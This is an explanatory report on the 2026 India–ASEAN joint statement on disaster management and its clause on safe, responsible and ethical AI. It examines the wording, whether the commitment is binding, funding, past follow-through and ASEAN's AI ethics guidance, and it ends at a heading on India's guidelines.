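# The India–ASEAN commitment to ethical AI in disaster management

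## What did India and ASEAN agree in Manila, and why?

On 17 November 2026, India and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a joint statement on disaster management at their 23rd summit, in Manila. The statement covers preparation, relief and rebuilding for natural hazards such as earthquakes, floods and cyclones. In one clause, the governments pledged to promote the "safe, responsible and ethical" application of artificial intelligence (AI) in assessing disaster risks, warning people and coordinating help.

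ASEAN is an intergovernmental body of 11 states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Five of them founded it in Bangkok in August 1967, and its secretariat is in Jakarta, according to The Tribune's *Not just trade but also cultural relations*. India is not a member, but it became a "dialogue partner", ASEAN's term for an outside country with formal ties, in stages between 1992 and 1995. India and ASEAN held their first summit in 2002, according to ASEAN's overview of the relationship (2026). In Manila, leaders of the ASEAN states met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, according to *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. The Philippines hosted the meeting as ASEAN's chair for the year.

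The document's name is the ASEAN-India Joint Statement on Cooperation in Disaster Management, though some press reports call it the Joint Statement on Disaster Preparedness and Management. This account relies on Indian news reports that quote or summarise the text, not on the official document. The fullest summary, webindia123's *ASEAN-India Summit adopts joint statement to strengthen disaster management cooperation in Manila*, relies on India's Ministry of External Affairs. IANS quotes several clauses word for word, including the one on AI.

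### The AI clause

Under the clause, the governments are to "promote" the "safe, responsible and ethical application" of three technologies: artificial intelligence, machine learning and big data analytics. The clause names three uses for them, which are assessing the risk of disasters, warning people early and coordinating the response. All of this is to be done "in accordance with national laws and regulations".

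*ASEAN-India agree to enhance cooperation in disaster management* (The Indian Awaaz, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to "explore" the use of AI, which would leave open whether they use it at all. IANS quotes the clause with the word "promote", which goes further but is ambiguous. Perhaps the governments want more AI in disaster work and add that it should be ethical, or perhaps they assume AI will spread and want to keep it ethical. A dozen new flood-forecasting models would satisfy a government that simply wants more AI, but one that cares mainly about the ethics would also have to show how it tested those models and what people can do when one of them is wrong.

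The three technologies overlap. Artificial intelligence, the broadest term, covers computer systems that do tasks that otherwise need human judgement, such as recognising a flooded street in an aerial photograph. Machine learning is the usual way of building such systems today. Engineers fit a computer model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. A programmer could write the rule "send a warning when the river passes four metres". With machine learning, the programmer supplies twenty years of rainfall and river readings, and the computer works out how high the river downstream tends to get after a given amount of rain upstream. Big data analytics means looking for patterns in data too large, too fast-moving or too mixed for ordinary methods, such as satellite images combined with phone signals and rain-gauge readings. It often involves machine learning but can also be plain statistics.

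Because the clause lists all three, nobody has to decide whether a tool counts as AI before the clause applies to it. The wording covers both a statistical map of landslide risk and a chatbot that answers questions about evacuation routes.

The three uses follow the order of a disaster:

- **Risk assessment** happens beforehand. Officials estimate what could happen, where, how often and with what losses. A town council that wants to build a school might consult a map of the streets most likely to flood, and choose a different plot.
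- **Early warning** means detecting or forecasting a hazard and getting a usable message to people in time to act. A phone alert that tells a fishing village to move to high ground is an early warning; a correct forecast that never leaves the weather office is not.
- **Response coordination** takes place during and after the event. Somebody has to decide which help goes where and who provides it. Three villages may need the same helicopter, and a dispatcher must choose.

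The clause applies the same three adjectives to all of these uses, although their errors differ. A flood map can be wrong for years before anyone notices. Errors in warnings become clear within hours. A false alarm causes an unnecessary evacuation and reduces public trust, while a missed warning leaves people unprepared for a real disaster. During relief work, an error about where people are stranded sends rescuers to the wrong place and leaves those people waiting.

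None of the news reports defines "safe", "responsible" or "ethical". In ordinary speech, a safe system does not injure people whether it works or fails, a responsible user answers for the results, and ethical use means treating people fairly and respecting their rights. IANS leaves "safe" out of its headline and opening paragraph, though safety is probably what people on the beach care about most in a tsunami warning.

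The reservation for national law is important because it makes the commitment depend on twelve different legal systems, India's and those of the 11 ASEAN states. The same flood model could carry one set of duties in Vietnam and another in India, and nothing in the quoted wording would make either government adjust. The two sides therefore agreed on wording without setting a common standard. The next sentence encourages research institutions on both sides to cooperate on disaster-resilient technologies and infrastructure standards. This is the closest the quoted passage comes to joint technical work, and it doesn't mention standards for AI.

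### The rest of the statement

AI is a small part of the statement, most of which covers how public agencies will communicate, train together and send help. One IANS story put AI in its headline, but another from the same day, Prokerala's *India and ASEAN agree to enhance cooperation on early warning systems* (2026), describes the statement at some length without mentioning AI.

Four organisations matter most for this. The ASEAN Committee on Disaster Management (ACDM) brings together the disaster agencies of the member states. It endorses regional plans, including, in August 2025, the ASEAN Secretariat's *AADMER Work Programme 2026-2030* (2025), a five-year plan under the region's disaster treaty, the ASEAN Agreement on Disaster Management and Emergency Response (AADMER). The ASEAN Coordinating Centre for Humanitarian Assistance on disaster management (AHA Centre) is the operational body,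 which monitors disasters and coordinates regional help. Their main Indian counterpart is the National Disaster Management Authority (NDMA). India also has a National Institute of Disaster Management, which trains officials.

The AHA Centre and the NDMA had already signed a memorandum of intent before the Manila meeting, in Brunei on 24 October 2024, according to ASEAN. It covers coordination during large disasters, exchange of information, and contributions to ASEAN's stockpile of relief goods. It also covers collaboration in "advanced information technology, remote sensing, and early warning systems" (remote sensing is observation from satellites or aircraft). In December 2025, a team from the AHA Centre visited India to advance the memorandum and met the NDMA, the home ministry, the meteorological department and the national disaster response force. The AI clause therefore extends work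 that the agencies had already agreed to do. The Manila text adds an explicit reference to AI, conditions on its use, and the backing of heads of government.

The leaders agreed that the ACDM, the AHA Centre and the NDMA should consult regularly and look for ways to do so within the ACDM's existing meetings. They also agreed to cooperate more closely on early warning for earthquakes, tsunamis, floods, cyclones and landslides. They will share satellite data, seismic readings and weather forecasts, though only "on a voluntary basis" and within national law, as Prokerala reports. That condition matters for AI because a model fitted to one country's rivers may do badly on a neighbour's.

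Space is the oldest part of the data cooperation. The statement builds on an ASEAN-India programme that started in 2013 and now runs until 2029. The programme aims to set up stations in ASEAN countries that receive and process satellite data, and to train people to use them. By August 2026 it had trained 82 scientists and researchers from the region, according to ASEAN. In June 2024, 14 participants from member states took a two-week course on using geographic data to reduce disaster risk. These numbers are small for 11 countries, but they suggest that some of the people who would have to run AI tools on satellite images already know their Indian colleagues.

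For preparedness, the two sides promised regular exercises, simulation drills and exchanges of response personnel. For relief, they will "facilitate" rapid deployment, but only when the affected state asks for it or consents. ASEAN sets the same condition on help among its own members, so the condition is no sign of particular distrust towards India. A leaders' statement published by ASEAN (2026) makes the deployment of people, equipment and relief goods depend on "the consent of the receiving Member State". Press summaries of the relief clause agreed with India also use "Member State", ASEAN's usual term for its own members, so the drafters may have had Indian help for Southeast Asia in mind more than help in the other direction.

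The statement similarly limits the role of armed forces. It encourages militaries and civil defence agencies to cooperate through the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus, a forum for defence ministers from ASEAN and eight partner countries, including India, China and the United States. Civilian authorities keep the primary role, and military assets are a last resort. AI makes the line between civilian and military roles harder to enforce, because satellite images used to find a stranded village can also be used to find a naval base. The news summaries do not cover this problem.

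In the remaining clauses, the governments agreed to share experience of rebuilding after disasters, including environmentally sustainable methods, and to support training for people in vulnerable situations. They also promised to promote the "meaningful participation" of women, young people, older people and people with disabilities in preparing for disasters and recovering from them. Disaster officials will train together through ASEAN and AHA Centre programmes and India's National Institute of Disaster Management, with scholarships and technical exchanges. The participation clause is separate from the AI clause, and the press accounts mention no link between them. The two could easily be linked, since older villagers, for example, could tell the designers of a warning system that text messages alone fail people who cannot read.

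The leaders gave the ACDM, other ASEAN bodies and their Indian counterparts the task of carrying this out. These bodies are to "identify concrete activities" in line with the Plan of Action, which lists the areas where ASEAN and India intend to cooperate from 2026 to 2030, and to report progress through existing channels. The summaries therefore describe no AI project, and how firmly any of the clauses binds the governments is a separate question.

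### The reasons the governments gave

The reason given in the statement is that India and ASEAN face shared hazards. According to webindia123, both sides recognised earthquakes, tsunamis, floods, cyclones, extreme heat and landslides as common to them. The leaders also acknowledged that these hazards do the most harm to people who are already vulnerable.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed roughly 230,000 people in more than a dozen countries. Indonesia had by far the most deaths, and India and Thailand each had thousands. The waves took about two hours to travel from the Indonesian island of Sumatra to the Indian mainland, but the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system to alert people in that time. On 28 March 2025, an earthquake in central Myanmar killed more than 3,700 people and brought down an unfinished tower block in Bangkok, about 1,000 kilometres away. In late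 November 2025, floods and landslides killed more than 1,000 people on Sumatra and well over 100 in southern Thailand.

How much a warning could have helped varies greatly among these events. Forecasters can often predict a storm's heavy rain days ahead, and a tsunami that crosses an ocean can be detected hours before it arrives. An earthquake allows seconds of warning at best, and usually none close to the epicentre, so in a case like Myanmar's the useful measures are stronger buildings and quicker rescue. Shared exposure is therefore a good argument for the statement as a whole but a weaker one for AI in particular, because how much AI can contribute depends on the hazard.

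Some ASEAN leaders made the same case. At the summit in the Philippine International Convention Center, Indonesia's president Prabowo Subianto cited the shared experience of countries around the Indian Ocean in calling for stronger early warning, more resilient coastal infrastructure and better coordinated response, according to Indonesia Tribune's *President Prabowo Advocates for Enhanced ASEAN-India Collaboration in Health and Disaster Management* (2026). Early warning and response coordination are also two of the three uses in the AI clause, though the article does not mention AI.

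India had been building up to an agreement of this kind for at least a year. At the previous summit, in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, Modi told ASEAN's leaders that India "has stood firmly with its ASEAN friends in every disaster" (transcript on his office's website, PMIndia, *PM's opening remarks during the 22nd ASEAN India Summit*). He also promised that India would continue to act as a "First Responder" in its neighbourhood (PMIndia, *PM's participation in the 22nd ASEAN India Summit in Kuala Lumpur*). The Philippine president, Marcos, welcomed an Indian contribution of 5 million US dollars to disaster management cooperation with ASEAN (*Intervention by President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. at the 22nd ASEAN-India Summit*).

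The closest thing to a stated reason for the technological side is Modi's argument in Manila that India and ASEAN should create technologies together instead of merely consuming them, and should work together to train their people. IANS's paraphrase of his remark does not connect it with disasters or AI. The remark could help explain the AI clause, since a flood model built with Thai or Philippine data and engineers is likely to suit local rivers better than one bought ready-made, but this connection is an inference. Modi also proposed nine initiatives at the summit, ranging from free electronic visas for tourists to a space hackathon. Disaster management is one element of a maritime cooperation plan among them, but the published list does not include AI.

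AI was already part of the India–ASEAN relationship by November 2026, so a mention of it in a joint text on almost any subject would not have been surprising. The two sides adopted a joint statement on digital transformation in 2024, and in February 2026 a deputy secretary-general of ASEAN was guest of honour at a session of India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to ASEAN, the session dealt with the workforce and economic growth.

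### What analysts read into it

The analyst Sankalp Gurjar also sees a political motive. In *Geopolitical Monitor*, he argues that India and ASEAN want "a middle path between an assertive China and an unpredictable America". IANS's *ASEAN-India Summit reinforced relationship and renewed momentum* (2026) reports his reasoning that both sides worry about China's hold on global supply chains and its use of rare-earth exports as a weapon. They find the American presence in the region useful but fear American isolationism and protectionism. Disaster work is part of the argument because it pools national capabilities for a humanitarian purpose, and working together in relief operations builds trust and goodwill.

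Others had made similar points before the summit. Raghu Gururaj, a former Indian diplomat, wrote in June that India's presence does not resolve ASEAN's dilemma between Washington and Beijing but makes it "more manageable" by giving ASEAN more choice of partners (quoted in Prokerala's *India playing 'inherently valuable' role in Southeast Asia*, 2026). In *The Indo-Pacific Returns to Centrestage*, Hasnain (2026), a retired Indian general who is now governor of Bihar, discussed the Manila meetings in the context of stretched American commitments and China's conduct at sea.

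This political reading is plausible as a general account of why India and ASEAN are drawing closer, but less convincing as an explanation of the disaster statement. The news summaries of the text mention neither China nor the United States, and Modi named no country when he called in Manila for "cooperation, and not competition". The New Indian Express' *PM Modi calls for 'cooperation, not competition' at ASEAN-India Summit* (2026) made the connection to concerns about China's military assertiveness. Gururaj and Hasnain have also both served the Indian state, and an official in Hanoi or Jakarta might describe ASEAN's motives differently. The political reading does have some support, because disaster relief suits governments that want to work together without appearing to take sides. Hardly anyone objects to it, and the rules on consent and civilian control keep it from looking like an alliance.

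Another, more ordinary explanation is that the leaders needed a joint statement to adopt at the summit, and earlier ones had not covered disaster management. Gurjar's list of those statements, as reported by IANS, supports this. They covered the Indo-Pacific in 2021, the India–ASEAN strategic partnership in 2022, maritime cooperation and food security in 2023, digital transformation in 2024 and sustainable tourism in 2025. The timing was also convenient, since ASEAN's new five-year disaster programme and its five-year Plan of Action with India both began in 2026.

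## Does the commitment bind anyone, and is it likely to be carried out?

The leaders' commitment is political, and nothing in its reported wording makes it legally binding. A government that ignored the AI clause might face diplomatic embarrassment, but no other government could take it to court. Implementation depends on officials and funding, and the results of earlier India–ASEAN agreements give some indication of how likely it is.

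### A statement and a treaty

The Vienna Convention of 1969, which sets out the main rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Calling the commitment a "joint statement" therefore doesn't determine whether it is binding. In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that Bahrain and Qatar had bound themselves through the minutes of a meeting, because their foreign ministers had signed a text that recorded definite undertakings. In 1978, the same court found that a communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had not committed their countries to submit a dispute to the court. Judges look at the wording and the circumstances to decide whether the governments meant to accept a legal duty.

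The reported clauses from Manila show no such sign. Governments are to "promote", "encourage" and "explore", within their national laws. The *ASEAN-India Joint Statement on Advancing Digital Transformation* (2024), an earlier text by the same parties, probably shows the usual form. It has no clause on ratification (the step by which a state formally accepts a treaty), entry into force or disputes. Its last clause assigns follow-up to "relevant bodies".

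India and ASEAN chose a non-binding commitment on disasters and AI, though they have made binding agreements on other subjects. According to ASEAN, they signed one on trade in goods in 2009 and others on services and investment in 2014, and India joined the region's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in 2003.

There is also a binding treaty on disasters, AADMER, but only among ASEAN members. They signed it on 26 July 2005, seven months after the Indian Ocean tsunami, and it has been in force since 24 December 2009, according to the Asian Disaster Reduction Center in Japan (ADRC, 2025). Simm (2016), in *Disaster Response in Southeast Asia*, notes that admirers rank it among the world's best practice, partly because binding agreements on disasters are unusual.

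The treaty (ASEAN, 2005) uses "shall" where the leaders in Manila used "promote". Each party must identify the disaster risks in its territory, assign each hazard a risk level using agreed criteria, and send the results to the AHA Centre at agreed intervals. Parties must set up early warning arrangements and review them periodically. When a neighbour asks for help, or for information about a disaster that may cross the border, they must respond promptly. They must also pass any laws needed to carry out these duties, hold a yearly conference, and report on what they have done.

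Even so, the treaty gives its parties wide discretion. The duty on early warning applies "as appropriate". A state that receives a request for help must answer quickly but may refuse. States decide which equipment to put on standby, and their payments into the treaty's fund are voluntary. They settle disputes "amicably by consultation or negotiation", without a court or an arbitrator. The treaty's practical advantage over a joint statement is that a party can cite the article another party has broken, whereas a government unhappy with its neighbour's efforts to "promote" ethical AI has no article to cite.

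India is not a party to AADMER and cannot join under the present text, which is open only to ASEAN's member states. The treaty could still affect Indian rescue teams because its rules on assistance cover help from any state or organisation. Under those rules, the receiving country directs the work overall, and foreign military personnel may not carry arms. An Indian unit in the Philippines would probably work on those terms because the Philippines, as host, would insist on them.

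The 2005 treaty does not mention AI, and its general duty to exchange technology does not help anyone decide how to test a flood model. The region's disaster law therefore has no binding counterpart to the AI clause.

### What the verbs leave open

The commitment to "promote" the ethical application of AI requires little. A government could satisfy the wording by paying for a regional flood model and publishing the model's test results, or just by hosting a seminar. Only a government that did nothing would clearly fall short.

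"Encourage", the verb used for cooperation between research institutions, is weaker still, because the institutions would have to do the work and perhaps find the money. The weakest verb is "explore". IANS reports that the two sides agreed to "explore modalities for regular consultations", which means they will consider how to hold regular meetings.

The firmest wording in the reported text is in the follow-up clause quoted by IANS, where the leaders "task" officials with identifying activities and reporting on progress. If no list of activities exists in two years, anyone will be able to see that the officials did not do what the leaders asked. But the news reports mention no deadline for the list, no budget, and no measurable indicator of progress, such as the share of flood warnings that reach a village in time. Without such an indicator, officials could report progress in good faith after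 almost any activity.

Twelve governments with very different budgets and technical staff could all accept a word as vague as "promote". If the commitment had required an audit of every warning model, each government would have had to consult its own lawyers and finance ministry, and some might not have agreed.

### The route from Manila to a project

Choosing activities falls mainly to the ACDM and, on the Indian side, presumably the NDMA. The committee works through three groups, according to the ASEAN Secretariat's AADMER work programme for 2026 to 2030. The first handles risk assessment, early warning and prevention, and the second handles preparedness, response and recovery. The third handles "global leadership", which includes research publications, training and the use of "innovation and advanced technologies". An AI project for early warning would therefore fall under both the first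 and third groups, and would also involve the second if it covered response coordination. Unless the committee names a lead group, AI could easily become a side task for all three.

AI has a modest place in the work programme, which has five priority programmes, 15 outcomes and 44 outputs. The list of abbreviations includes AI, but the executive summary does not mention it, and the closest it comes is the phrase about innovation. But at a conference for the work programme's partners, a representative of IRDR, an international research programme on disaster risk, listed "scaling AI-driven tools tailored for ASEAN" among possible areas of cooperation.

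The activities must also be in line with the Plan of Action, which ASEAN and India adopted in Kuala Lumpur on 10 July 2025, sixteen months before the Manila summit. This requirement excludes little, because the plan's items are broad enough to admit almost any AI project for disasters. The plan doesn't bind anyone either, since in it ASEAN and India only "endeavour to pursue cooperation" in a long list of areas.

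Item 2.7.1 of the plan, on information and communications technology (ICT), lists "Artificial Intelligence" and "ICT in Disaster Management" as topics for training and knowledge sharing, alongside e-commerce and 5G. Section 2.12, on AI, covers skills, frameworks for managing risk, wider access to AI resources, and studies of how to assess whether a system is fair and robust. It also provides for "safety testing of multilingual AI models". Such testing would be useful in this region because a warning chatbot may work well in English but badly in Khmer or Tetum, and officials in Delhi or Jakarta might not notice.

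Section 3.1, on disasters, comes later in the plan and has four items. ASEAN and India are to support the ACDM's work, encourage regular consultations between the ACDM and India, work together under the AADMER programme, and fully carry out the memorandum of intent between the AHA Centre and the NDMA. The AADMER item specifically mentions "climate modelling and forecasting capacities" and better communication of risks to the public. AI could contribute to both, but none of the four items refers to it.

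The plan treats AI and disasters mostly as separate subjects, and the Manila clause joined them. Officials could start an AI project without amending the plan, but they would have to get digital and disaster agencies to work together, since the people who know how to test an AI model seldom work in the same ministry as the people who issue flood warnings. In their instruction, the leaders named only the disaster committee and left the digital agencies among the other "relevant" bodies.

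The two sides are to review the plan regularly and send progress reports to the yearly meeting of ASEAN's foreign ministers with their Indian counterpart. That meeting took place in July in both 2023 and 2025, so the first one to review progress since Manila will probably be in mid-2027. Within ASEAN, the ACDM formulates the disaster programme and carries it out. With help from the secretariat, it also monitors the programme through its own meetings, a mid-term review and an end-term review. The committee may be quite candid about delays, but because it is reviewing its own work, it has little reason to look for failures.

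### Where the money could come from

No report of the joint statement mentions a budget. Under the Plan of Action, projects "may be implemented under appropriate funding support", and the plan names four existing funds. The amounts below come from ASEAN's August 2026 overview. The last column is an inference from each fund's purpose, because none of them has a published budget line for AI in disaster work.

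| Fund | Stated Indian contribution | Purpose | What it might pay for under the AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN-India Fund | No amount given | General cooperation, including disaster management | Courses, exercises and visits |
| ASEAN-India Green Fund | 5 million US dollars at the start, in 2010 | Pilot projects on adapting to climate change and limiting it | A trial of flood or heat forecasting |
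| ASEAN-India Science and Technology Development Fund | 1 million dollars at first, raised to 5 million in 2016, and another 5 million in 2022 | Joint research and development | Research on a shared model |
| ASEAN-India Fund for Digital Future | No amount given | Digital cooperation, especially shared public systems | AI tools and training for officials |

The Fund for Digital Future has the clearest link to AI, because the 2024 digital statement named the fund as the first source of money for its activities, which included AI. The obvious source for disaster work would be the 5 million dollars that President Marcos welcomed in October 2025, but ASEAN's overview from ten months later does not mention that money in its account of disaster cooperation.

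Other partners' money could also help. In April 2026, 37 countries and organisations pledged about 25 million dollars for the AADMER work programme, according to The Star's *37 partners pledge US$25mil to support Asean disaster management programme* (2026). Spread evenly over five years, that is about 5 million dollars a year for 11 countries and five priority programmes. The ASEAN Secretariat puts the region's economic losses from disasters between 2021 and 2025 at more than 3.1 billion dollars, over a hundred times the total pledged. India could also pay into the treaty's fund, which accepts outside contributions if the parties approve.

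Sums of this size would cover training and perhaps a pilot model for one river basin. National governments would have to pay from their own budgets for the gauges, radar and night-shift staff that a warning system needs every year.

### What became of earlier promises

The digital statement of October 2024 is the best precedent, because it also dealt with AI and left the details to officials. In its section on AI, ASEAN and India supported training for workers and work on skills and risk management. They also promised to collaborate on wider access to computing power, data sets and large general-purpose models, and welcomed joint studies on governance and standards.

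There has been some follow-up. The Fund for Digital Future was operating by January 2026, according to *ASEAN and India strengthen digital partnership*, an article on an Indian telecommunications news site. Indian and ASEAN digital ministers met that month, and a senior Indian official spoke of working with ASEAN on AI capacity, standards and practical uses, according to BTW Media's *India to collaborate on AI capacity with ASEAN*. He argued that innovation should go together with responsibility, transparency and public trust.

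The ministers' work plan for 2026 was less ambitious. Its three themes were ICT training, a conference of Indian and ASEAN regulators, and the deployment of telecommunications systems. None of these is AI, although the training could include it. ASEAN's summary of the plan also lists digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as those for identity and payments) and a centre of excellence in information technology, but no activity specifically on AI.

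The fullest follow-up to the AI promises is in the five-year Plan of Action. Most of its AI section repeats the 2024 statement nearly word for word, and the main addition is safety testing of multilingual models. Including the promises in the plan keeps them on the agenda and gives officials a basis for proposing projects. But fifteen months after the leaders adopted the statement, the yearly work plan still did not include the studies on fairness and robustness.

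The space programme, running since 2013, has lasted much longer and produced more. ASEAN and India originally planned to end it in 2021. By August 2026 it had trained 82 people, about six a year, but only ten of them had taken long courses. The ground facilities have been harder to set up. The Plan of Action refers to a station for tracking satellites and receiving and processing their data "in Viet Nam and Indonesia", but in August 2026 the Indonesian and Indian space agencies were still discussing how to cooperate at the Biak ground station in eastern Indonesia. A two-week course for a scientist requires a room, a teacher and an air ticket, while a ground station requires land, long-term funding and agreement on who controls the data. An AI warning system would raise similar questions.

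Maritime cooperation shows that even agreeing on a work plan can take months. In October 2025 the leaders declared 2026 the ASEAN-India Year of Maritime Cooperation and agreed to draw up a work plan for it. India submitted a draft in March 2026, but the two sides were still finalising it in August. By then they had tentatively scheduled a joint naval exercise off the Philippines for late September. Navies that already know each other can hold an exercise without a work plan. Disaster agencies might be able to hold a drill without one too, but they could hardly introduce a new AI system that way, because nobody has designed one yet.

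Leaders have been calling for the 2021 joint statement on the Indo-Pacific to be implemented for even longer. At the 2022 summit, ASEAN (2022) and India "looked forward to its full and effective implementation". ASEAN (2023) encouraged both sides "to exert concrete efforts to materialise" it, and ASEAN (2024) again wrote of materialising it, together with the 2023 maritime statement. Diplomatic texts repeat themselves for many reasons, and some projects may have gone ahead, but the repeated calls suggest that progress has been limited.

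The promise of regular consultations has a precedent. ASEAN's committee on transport and other connections met India separately in 2013 and 2014, but from 2016 India instead joined a yearly session with all of ASEAN's outside partners. India also supported six projects, worth about 7.18 million dollars, under an ASEAN plan for 2016 to 2020 that aimed to narrow the gap between richer and poorer members. One finished in January 2026, and another, which provides computer training in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam, should finish in 2027. Funded projects seem to get done, but well after the end of the plan they belong to.

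India and ASEAN have a short record of cooperation on disasters. The AHA Centre's working visit to India came fourteen months after the memorandum of intent. ASEAN's overview lists no further step between that visit and August 2026 and describes no joint AI work in disaster management.

The two sides judge their own record much more favorably. In February 2026, their joint committee expressed satisfaction with the "full and robust implementation of all measures" in the previous five-year plan, according to ASEAN (2026). The announcement gives no figures that would let an outsider check this claim. The claim may still be literally true, because a workshop can be enough to complete a measure that consists of promoting or exploring something. The AI clause could be completed in the same way.

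### Other partners are further along

India is one of many partners that help ASEAN with disasters, and several started earlier. The Star's *Asean to strengthen disaster resilience with Japan, China and South Korea* (2024) reports that the ACDM had held its eighth meeting with China and its seventh with South Korea by October 2024. The 2025 Plan of Action only encouraged regular consultations with India, and the Manila statement commits the two sides to exploring how to hold them. The wording suggests that no regular meeting existed in November 2026.

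South Korea also has a disaster work plan and current projects with ASEAN. One project trains member states in managing disaster risk, and another deals with "Advanced Science, Technology and Innovation" for disaster resilience, which could easily include AI. Japan paid for the drafting of the AADMER work programme, with the Asian Disaster Reduction Center as a consultant. The United Nations and ASEAN had a joint strategic plan on disaster management for 2021 to 2025, the fourth in a series, according to Nhan Dan's *Ninth ASEAN Ministerial Meeting on Disaster Management held*.

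The Manila statement addresses AI and its ethics more directly than these arrangements do, but it has much less institutional support. The reported agenda of the meeting with China covered resilience and risk reduction in general, and the Korean projects have broader titles. Yet a Korean or Japanese proposal for an AI tool could go to an existing meeting attended by someone who controls a budget, while India's officials would first have to settle when and how they meet.

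Outside these plans, India can build on the regional centre that its meteorological department runs in New Delhi. Under an arrangement backed by the United Nations, the centre issues cyclone advisories to the countries around the Bay of Bengal, including Myanmar and Thailand, and its forecasters routinely exchange information with their neighbours. If AI comes into India–ASEAN warnings soon, it may well come through channels like this one, and the joint statement would then give political support to work that meteorologists had started themselves.

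### Do soft promises help or get in the way?

Lawyers often call such texts "soft law", meaning commitments that states take seriously to some degree although no court can enforce them. Supporters argue that such commitments form habits. A joint statement takes effect on the day the leaders adopt it, while AADMER took more than four years to enter into force after it was signed, a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A joint statement also gives officials a reason to contact each other. A manager at the NDMA who wants money for joint training can now cite a text backed by the prime minister, and the yearly report to the foreign ministers gives her superiors a reason to want progress to report. Gurjar's point about trust and goodwill, reported by IANS, supports this view.

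ASEAN's history offers some support, because a non-binding promise did eventually lead to a binding treaty. In 1976 its members adopted a declaration on helping one another in natural disasters, and the preamble to AADMER, the treaty signed 29 years later, refers to it. But the preamble also refers to an emergency meeting in January 2005, eleven days after the tsunami, and ASEAN's members signed the treaty within seven months of the disaster. The tsunami made governments want the treaty, though decades of cooperation may have made it easier to write.

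Critics would answer that statements can take the place of action. Leaders need a result from a summit, and a text is the easiest to produce. The India–ASEAN summits have produced a new joint statement every year since 2021, usually on a new subject, so leaders move on to food security or tourism while officials are still working out what to do about the Indo-Pacific. The most visible result of the 2024 AI provisions was more text. In disaster work, the word "ethical" may also falsely reassure people that somebody is checking the AI behind their flood warnings when no one has that job.

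Both arguments fit part of the record. India and ASEAN have a fair record of running training courses, conferences and visits, which are cheap and popular with officials on both sides. They have done less well with shared facilities and with anything that needs joint control of data. On that basis, a course on AI for disaster managers looks likely within a year or two, perhaps with a small research project from the science fund. A warning model run jointly by India and several ASEAN states is much less likely before the Plan of Action ends in 2030. A common ethical test for such models is less likely still, unless the ACDM gives a named body the job and the money to do it.

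## What do "safe, responsible and ethical" require under existing rules?

The IANS and webindia123 accounts report no definition of "safe, responsible and ethical" and no reference to any existing AI guideline. Officials who want to know what the words require will therefore have to start from their own side's existing guidelines. ASEAN has a 2024 guide to AI ethics, which it extended in 2025, and India has had national guidelines since November 2025. All of these are voluntary. Binding duties would have to come from national law, which differs widely between the countries.

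### ASEAN's guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is intended as practical help for organisations that build or use AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", and its conclusion adds government agencies (ASEAN, 2024). In the guide's terms, a company or university that builds a flood model is a "developer", and the disaster agency that uses it is a "deployer". Most of the recommendations are for deployers. Fong (2024), writing for the ISEAS research institute in Singapore, considers the guide more a handbook for organisations than a "policy playbook for governments". The difference is small in disaster work, because the organisation using the AI is usually part of the government.

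The guide's seven principles, which include fairness, safety and accountability, describe what ASEAN means by ethical AI. Safety means assessing risks beforehand, reducing the known ones, and ensuring that people can step in or the system can switch itself off when it makes a dangerous decision. The guide doesn't define "responsible", but the principle of accountability comes close. It holds deployers answerable for the decisions of their AI systems and says they should at least record and correct any errors.

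An organisation assesses risk by asking how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. ASEAN suggests looking at the effect on people's lives and livelihoods, whether the harm is reversible, and whether those affected can obtain a remedy. Vulnerable groups deserve special attention. The organisation then places the system in one of three classes. A minimal-risk system may run largely by itself, a medium-risk system needs an appropriate degree of human control, and a high-risk system needs close control so that it cannot make dangerous decisions alone. A system is high-risk if the potential harm is severe, even if that harm is unlikely.

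The organisation then decides how much people should be involved in each decision. With a "human in the loop", the AI only advises and a person decides. For example, a duty officer might read a flood forecast and choose whether to sound the siren. With a "human over the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a "human out of the loop", nobody can override the system. ASEAN's example is an online shop's product recommendations, which do little damage when they are wrong.

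ASEAN generally recommends a human in the loop where harm is both severe and likely, but it accepts that this is sometimes impractical, as in high-speed financial trading. Earthquake alerts raise the same difficulty because they have to go out within seconds, whereas a river flood usually leaves hours for a person to decide. ASEAN also warns of "rubber stamping", and an officer who has seen many correct recommendations may start approving them without reading them.

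The guide does not list banned uses or specifically define a high-risk system, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) points out. ASEAN leaves each sector to define "harm", and the guide's principles and framework do not specifically address disaster management. They use the word "disaster" only in "disaster recovery plan", meaning a plan for getting computers running again. The six case studies come from companies and Singapore's government, and none concerns floods or earthquakes. The most useful one for a disaster agency describes how Singapore's government handles its own language-model products. Teams may experiment freely, but they need approval from a central working group before outsiders test a product and again before its full release.

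### Generative AI and later work on safety

ASEAN (2025) extended the guide to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and kept the same seven principles. The extension would cover a chatbot that answers questions about shelters or a program that drafts warnings in several languages. The 2024 guide remains the main reference for an ordinary model that predicts river levels.

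The extension states more openly what ASEAN has yet to settle. It now defines safety as reducing risk to an "acceptable level", which developers or deployers may set themselves, so a disaster agency could set the standard for its own chatbot. ASEAN recommends independent testing but calls reliable test methods a "work in progress" and notes the need for enough independent testers. It also proposes a common understanding of how to report AI failures, especially those that affect people's safety or access to services.

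These proposals are for ASEAN's policymakers, under headings that read "Areas for ASEAN to explore", and include no immediate steps for disaster agencies. Some of the practical projects in the extension could still help. One is SEA-LION, a family of language models from Singapore. According to ASEAN's list, it supports English and ten languages of the region, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. The list does not include Tetum, which most people in Timor-Leste speak. Timor-Leste joined ASEAN in October 2025, after both guides had come out.

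ASEAN has since published a roadmap for responsible AI covering 2025 to 2030, and in October 2025 its leaders agreed in Kuala Lumpur to establish an ASEAN AI Safety Network, through which national bodies can share research and testing methods. The network would be well suited to developing a common test for flood-warning models, but it is part of ASEAN's digital work, so the ACDM would have to request one.

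### India's guidelines

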